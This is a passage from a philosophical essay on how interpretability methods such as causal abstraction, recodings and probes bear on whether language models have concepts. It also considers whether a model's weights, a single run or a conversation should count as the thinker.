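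Räz's partial remedy is to combine methods that have different weaknesses. If a constructed picture and a direction found from examples both suggest that a state represents bridges, their agreement is better evidence than either result alone. This helps only if the methods can go wrong independently. If all the training pictures showed bridges over water, the constructed picture might well include water, and a person looking at it would probably still call it a bridge.

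### Matching a network to an algorithm

Examples mainly show what activates a state. Researchers can also study what the state does by trying to match the network to an algorithm, a method known as causal abstraction. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate it with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The participant sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. One algorithm for this has three steps:

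1. Check whether the first pair match.
2. Check whether the second pair match.
3. Answer "yes" if the two results agree.

To find out whether a network works this way, a researcher looks for a state that carries the result of the second step. She shows the network two circles, followed by a square and a star, and it correctly answers "no". She then replaces the candidate state with the one from a run in which the second pair matched. The algorithm would now answer "yes", so the network should too. She repeats this with many inputs and counts how often the network and the algorithm agree.

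Networks tend to spread such results over many units, so she must first recode the activation as a new list of numbers, some of which stand for the first result and some for the second. She changes the relevant numbers and converts the list back into an activation. Geiger and other colleagues had found that, for a network trained on this task, a rotation, one of the simplest ways of recoding, was enough to reveal the three steps.

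Recoding can also reveal steps that a circuit doesn't seem to contain. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit that checks the first pair and separately works out the final answer from all four objects. It has no component for the second pair, but a researcher could define a new quantity that is "yes" whenever the circuit's two results agree.

| First pair match | Second pair match | Final answer | First result and final answer agree |
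|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | yes |
| yes | no | no | no |
| no | yes | no | yes |
| no | no | yes | no |

The last column is identical to the second, so the new quantity perfectly tracks whether the second pair match. But to change it without changing the first result, the researcher would have to rewire the circuit so that its answer depended on different objects, rather than just alter an existing value.

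### Any network, any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the recoding can be as complicated as one likes, this method can match any network to any algorithm, given five assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a list, even if the list is infinite, as they do for written text.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
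- In every layer, each possible answer has some activation that leads to it.
- The network is big enough to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task, so it gives the same answers as the algorithm.

Because of the last assumption, the theorem covers only different ways of reaching the same answers, so it doesn't match a network that adds to an algorithm that multiplies. But how a network reaches its answers is exactly what matters for concepts, since a network that had memorised every answer could give the same answers as one that had learned a general rule.

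The second and third assumptions explain how such a match is possible. If an activation identifies the input that produced it, a complicated enough recoding can recover the whole input, run the algorithm on it and select an activation that the rest of the network will turn into the required answer. The recoding then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. Similarly, someone could use a specially written codebook to decode a page of the telephone directory into a sonnet.

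Sutter and colleagues also found such matches in practice. They tested language models on sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm had one intermediate step, which registered the order of the names. With a complicated recoding, models with random weights, which were untrained and couldn't do the task, matched the algorithm 100 per cent of the time. This went further than the theorem, which assumes that the network gives the right answers.

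This doesn't discredit every intervention. When Feng and Steinhardt swapped the markers that connect people with countries, they only added and subtracted average differences between activations. Such a simple operation couldn't have computed the answers by itself.

### Must the recoding be simple?

One reply to the theorem is to allow only simple recodings, such as rotations. Some of Sutter and colleagues' results support this. In a model with 410 million parameters, the rotation's match with the algorithm improved during training roughly as the model learned the task, while the most complicated recoding matched nearly perfectly from the start. The rotation therefore seems a better guide to what the model had learned, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't turn this intuition into a formal argument. The rotation also sometimes agreed with the algorithm more often than the model answered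 correctly, so it may have supplied part of the solution.

Networks also don't always store information simply. Geiger and colleagues mention small networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols by using the direction of a vector for the symbol and its size for the position. A rule that allowed only rotations could miss a code like this. Simple recodings can also produce false matches. According to *Parasite Features* (2026), some linear recodings, which only multiply and add, can link causally unrelated features so that they look like the one a researcher is looking for. In one example, the gender of a sentence's subject seemed to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

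### Predicting new cases

A better requirement is that the match hold in cases the researcher didn't use to find it. When Sutter and colleagues trained a recoding on some names and tested it on others, the match was poor, which suggests the recoding had partly memorised the names. The choice of new cases matters, because their recodings did work on new inputs of the same kind as the training inputs.

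Some evidence suggests that this requirement can identify useful states. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025), Huang, Tao and colleagues tried to predict whether language models would answer correctly on unfamiliar kinds of input. Predictions based on states with a known causal role did better than those based on other internal features. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a model that judges whether a price lies between two others. If a researcher changes the currency to Turkish lira and the state that carries the comparison still works, she has reason to expect a correct answer.

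Prediction is also relevant to concepts in particular, because a thinker can use a concept in new thoughts. A recoding that works only for the names it was trained on doesn't pick out anything the network could use with a new name. This makes prediction a more principled requirement than simplicity, although simple recodings may often be the ones that predict well.

Passing the tests doesn't settle every question about a state's content. Suppose a network judges well whether shapes match but always treats a certain oval as a circle. We could interpret it as running an algorithm that checks for sameness, or one that checks for sameness but makes an exception for this oval. The second algorithm predicts the network's answers perfectly, but on that interpretation the network correctly represents a slightly odd relation and never makes a mistake. To say that it misrepresents the oval, we have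 to prefer the algorithm that fits its behaviour less well.

Geiger and colleagues suggest two reasons for preferring the simpler algorithm. It may better predict what the network will do, and the larger system may treat the answer about the oval as an error and correct it. If more training removed the exception, that would be good evidence that the network had been representing sameness imperfectly. For a network that nobody will train again, the choice depends more on what the researcher wants to explain. Geiger and colleagues accept this, holding that claims about what a state represents depend on explanatory aims.

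### Who can think that the bridge is closed?

The generality constraint applies to a thinker, whereas functional-role tests apply to a state. Using those tests also requires specifying a system, since a state has its role only within one. Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, argues that anyone who attributes an ability should say what has it, when, for which tasks, and with which inputs and resources.

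Suppose the Eastport Bridge opened after a model finished training. A user tells the model that the bridge is closed, and later in the same conversation asks for a route to the hospital. The next day she asks for the route again in a new conversation.

| Candidate | Can it represent that the Eastport Bridge is closed? | Will it avoid the bridge the next day? |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | No, they contain nothing about this bridge | No |
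| One run of the model | Yes, while it processes her message | No, the run is over |
| The conversation | Yes, as long as the message stays in the text | No, the new conversation starts without it |
| The model with a file of notes | Yes | Yes, if it saved a note and reads it |

The weights provide a lasting ability to apply *closed* to many things, but they produce no thoughts about the Eastport Bridge without some text to process. A run, here the calculation of a single token, has a state that concerns the bridge, but a run is an event, and it makes little sense to ask what else an event could think. In the conversation, the same weights process a growing text, so the model can go on to consider whether the bridge is open or the tunnel is closed. The generality constraint fits the conversation best, but the conversation also includes the user's words, and a tester mustn't credit the model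 with conclusions the user supplied.

In reversal curse experiments, models could reverse a fact that was in their prompt but often not one they had learned in training. A tester asking whether "the model" could recombine the fact would therefore reach a different verdict depending on whether she meant the weights or the conversation.

Adding tools makes it easier still to pass a test. Wu discusses systems that solve ARC puzzles, in which a few examples illustrate an unstated rule. In one approach, a model proposes many programs, other software checks them against the examples, and an interpreter runs the selected one. Success shows that the whole system can find the rule, but not that the model could do so alone. If a tester could add a tool whenever the system failed, she could fill any gap in its abilities. She therefore has to choose which system to test beforehand, just as anyone who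 restricts the generality constraint to suitable categories has to choose those categories in advance.

### Judging the states or the whole system

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, focus mainly on the language model when they discuss representation and on the chatbot built on it when they discuss action. Drawing on existing theories of representation, they argue that the model's activations meet five conditions: they carry information about the world, affect the model's output, take part in familiar patterns of reasoning, share the structure of what they represent, and result from a process of selection such as training.

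Having beliefs and desires also requires stable dispositions to act. The way models play games suggests that they may be able to plan, but Goldstein and Levinstein call the evidence inconclusive. So in their view there is good evidence of states with content, but it is still an open question whether anything has the beliefs and desires that such states usually support.

Their survey gives a good reason to believe that the activations have some content. It is less helpful for determining which content, because the theories can assign different contents to the same state. If a state responds to bridges and to large dams, but training preserved it because it helped with sentences about bridges, a theory based on information might imply that it represents both, while one based on selection might imply that it represents only bridges.

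Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever (2025) start instead from the whole system. As Goldstein and Levinstein describe their argument, language models have beliefs and desires because they can answer questions and make suggestions. We ordinarily credit people with beliefs in the same way, based on what they say and do, without examining their brains. Cappelen and Dever also deny that studying a model's internal mechanisms is either necessary or sufficient for finding its mental states. According to Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, they support this by imagining a "Chomsky module" that constrains what a brain does without being directly part of its neural circuits. Someone who studied only the firing of neurons would never discover the module, but would need it to explain how the brain works.

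One advantage of starting from the whole system is that there is a thinker from the outset. But the ordinary practice of attributing beliefs developed for people, each of whom has one body and a continuous memory. It doesn't settle whether a chatbot holding a thousand separate conversations is one believer or a thousand. People also say that a car's navigation system "thinks" they are on another road, but few would defend the remark if pressed.

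Friedman and Duede also begin with behaviour, but they largely set aside whether models have mental states. They treat a language model as a participant in conversations, and they want researchers to vary its training, instructions, prompts, tools and how much of the earlier conversation it receives. They compare this with the study of electric fish, in which biologists discovered an important filtering mechanism only after watching how the fish caught prey.

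Their main criticism of internal evidence concerns the difference between believing something and accepting it. An ambulance dispatcher may think that a bridge has probably reopened but plan as if it were closed, because a mistake could cost a life. She accepts that it is closed without believing it. If she were sending a pizza, she might route it over the bridge. To tell belief from acceptance, one has to vary the stakes and the evidence separately, holding one fixed while changing the other. Training a probe on a list of true and false sentences doesn't vary them in this way.

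This is a fair criticism of most experiments with truth probes, but it doesn't favour behaviour over internal evidence. A researcher could measure the state that marks "the bridge is closed" as true while varying the stakes. If the state stayed the same and only the route changed, she would have evidence of acceptance that the route alone might not provide. Behaviour also can't always distinguish a system with reusable concepts from one with a separate mechanism for every thought. Friedman and Duede don't reject internal methods, and their proposal is most convincing as advice about which experiments to combine with those methods.

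### Content without a mind

Chalmers introduces "generalised propositional attitudes" to discuss what a system represents without first deciding whether it has a mind. These attitudes are like beliefs and desires but need not be mental states. For example, a thermostat could represent that it is 60 degrees and have the goal of making it 70. Chalmers would like researchers to build a "thought logging" system that lists an AI system's attitudes as they change. He locates active attitudes in a network's activations and lasting ones in its weights.

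A log of generalised attitudes would not show which contents are conceptual. A thermostat may represent the temperature of a room, but it can't represent the temperature of anything else, or think that the room is large. It fails even Carruthers's weak version of the generality constraint, so whatever content it has is nonconceptual. The log would therefore mix conceptual and nonconceptual contents, and someone would still have to apply the tests to separate them. It would also have to be a log of some particular system. In the Eastport example, the entry "the bridge is closed" would appear in a log of the conversation but not in a log of the weights.

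Chalmers also accepts that contents can be indeterminate. He notes that theories based on how a system uses a state work better for abstract concepts than theories based on information, but often leave several interpretations open. He also thinks there are several notions of belief, so disputes about which systems really believe things are partly verbal. This seems right about the word "belief", but whether a system can combine what it learned about a bridge with what it learned about a tunnel does not depend on what we call the result.

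### Using a map and making one

A system may have a representation and use it perfectly but be unable to acquire another. Wu illustrates this with two systems that have the same map of six places and the passages between them. Both use the same search procedure, so each can identify which places connect and find the shortest route between any two, including routes nobody has asked about.

Both systems then receive reports on which of the 15 possible passages between the six places exist in a different network. One system uses the reports to make a new map, while the other keeps answering questions from its old one. Before the reports arrived, even asking every possible question about the original map could not have distinguished the two systems. Wu concludes that using a representation, however well, doesn't show an ability to acquire new ones.

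A second example uses rules that classify devices by four features, each present or absent, giving 16 kinds of device. Wu lists six possible rules and shows that six well-chosen examples are enough to identify the right one. A system might be able to apply any of these rules when told it, but not to work out a rule from the examples. Learning from a definition and learning from cases are therefore also separate abilities.

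The six examples are enough only because the learner already knows that one of the six rules is correct. They leave ten kinds of device unclassified, and if these could be classified in any way, 2¹⁰, or 1,024, classifications would fit the examples. Räz's problem about examples therefore applies to the system learning a concept as well as to the researcher trying to identify it. Both need some prior restriction on which concepts are candidates.

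Wu applies the distinction to the Golden Gate Bridge feature. The feature is evidence that Claude 3 Sonnet can recognise that bridge, but not that the model could learn to pick out an unfamiliar bridge from new observations. That would need a separate test. Wu doesn't claim that language models lack this ability, or that having a concept requires it.

The generality constraint doesn't require the ability to form new concepts. Someone who lost that ability after a brain injury could still recombine her old concepts. But people who hear that a model "has learned the concept of a bridge" may assume that it can learn other concepts in the same way. Whether it can depends on what we take to have the concept. Training produced the bridge feature and ended before anyone used the model. Within a conversation, a model may still be able to learn a new rule from examples without any change to its weights,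 and then lose it when the conversation ends.
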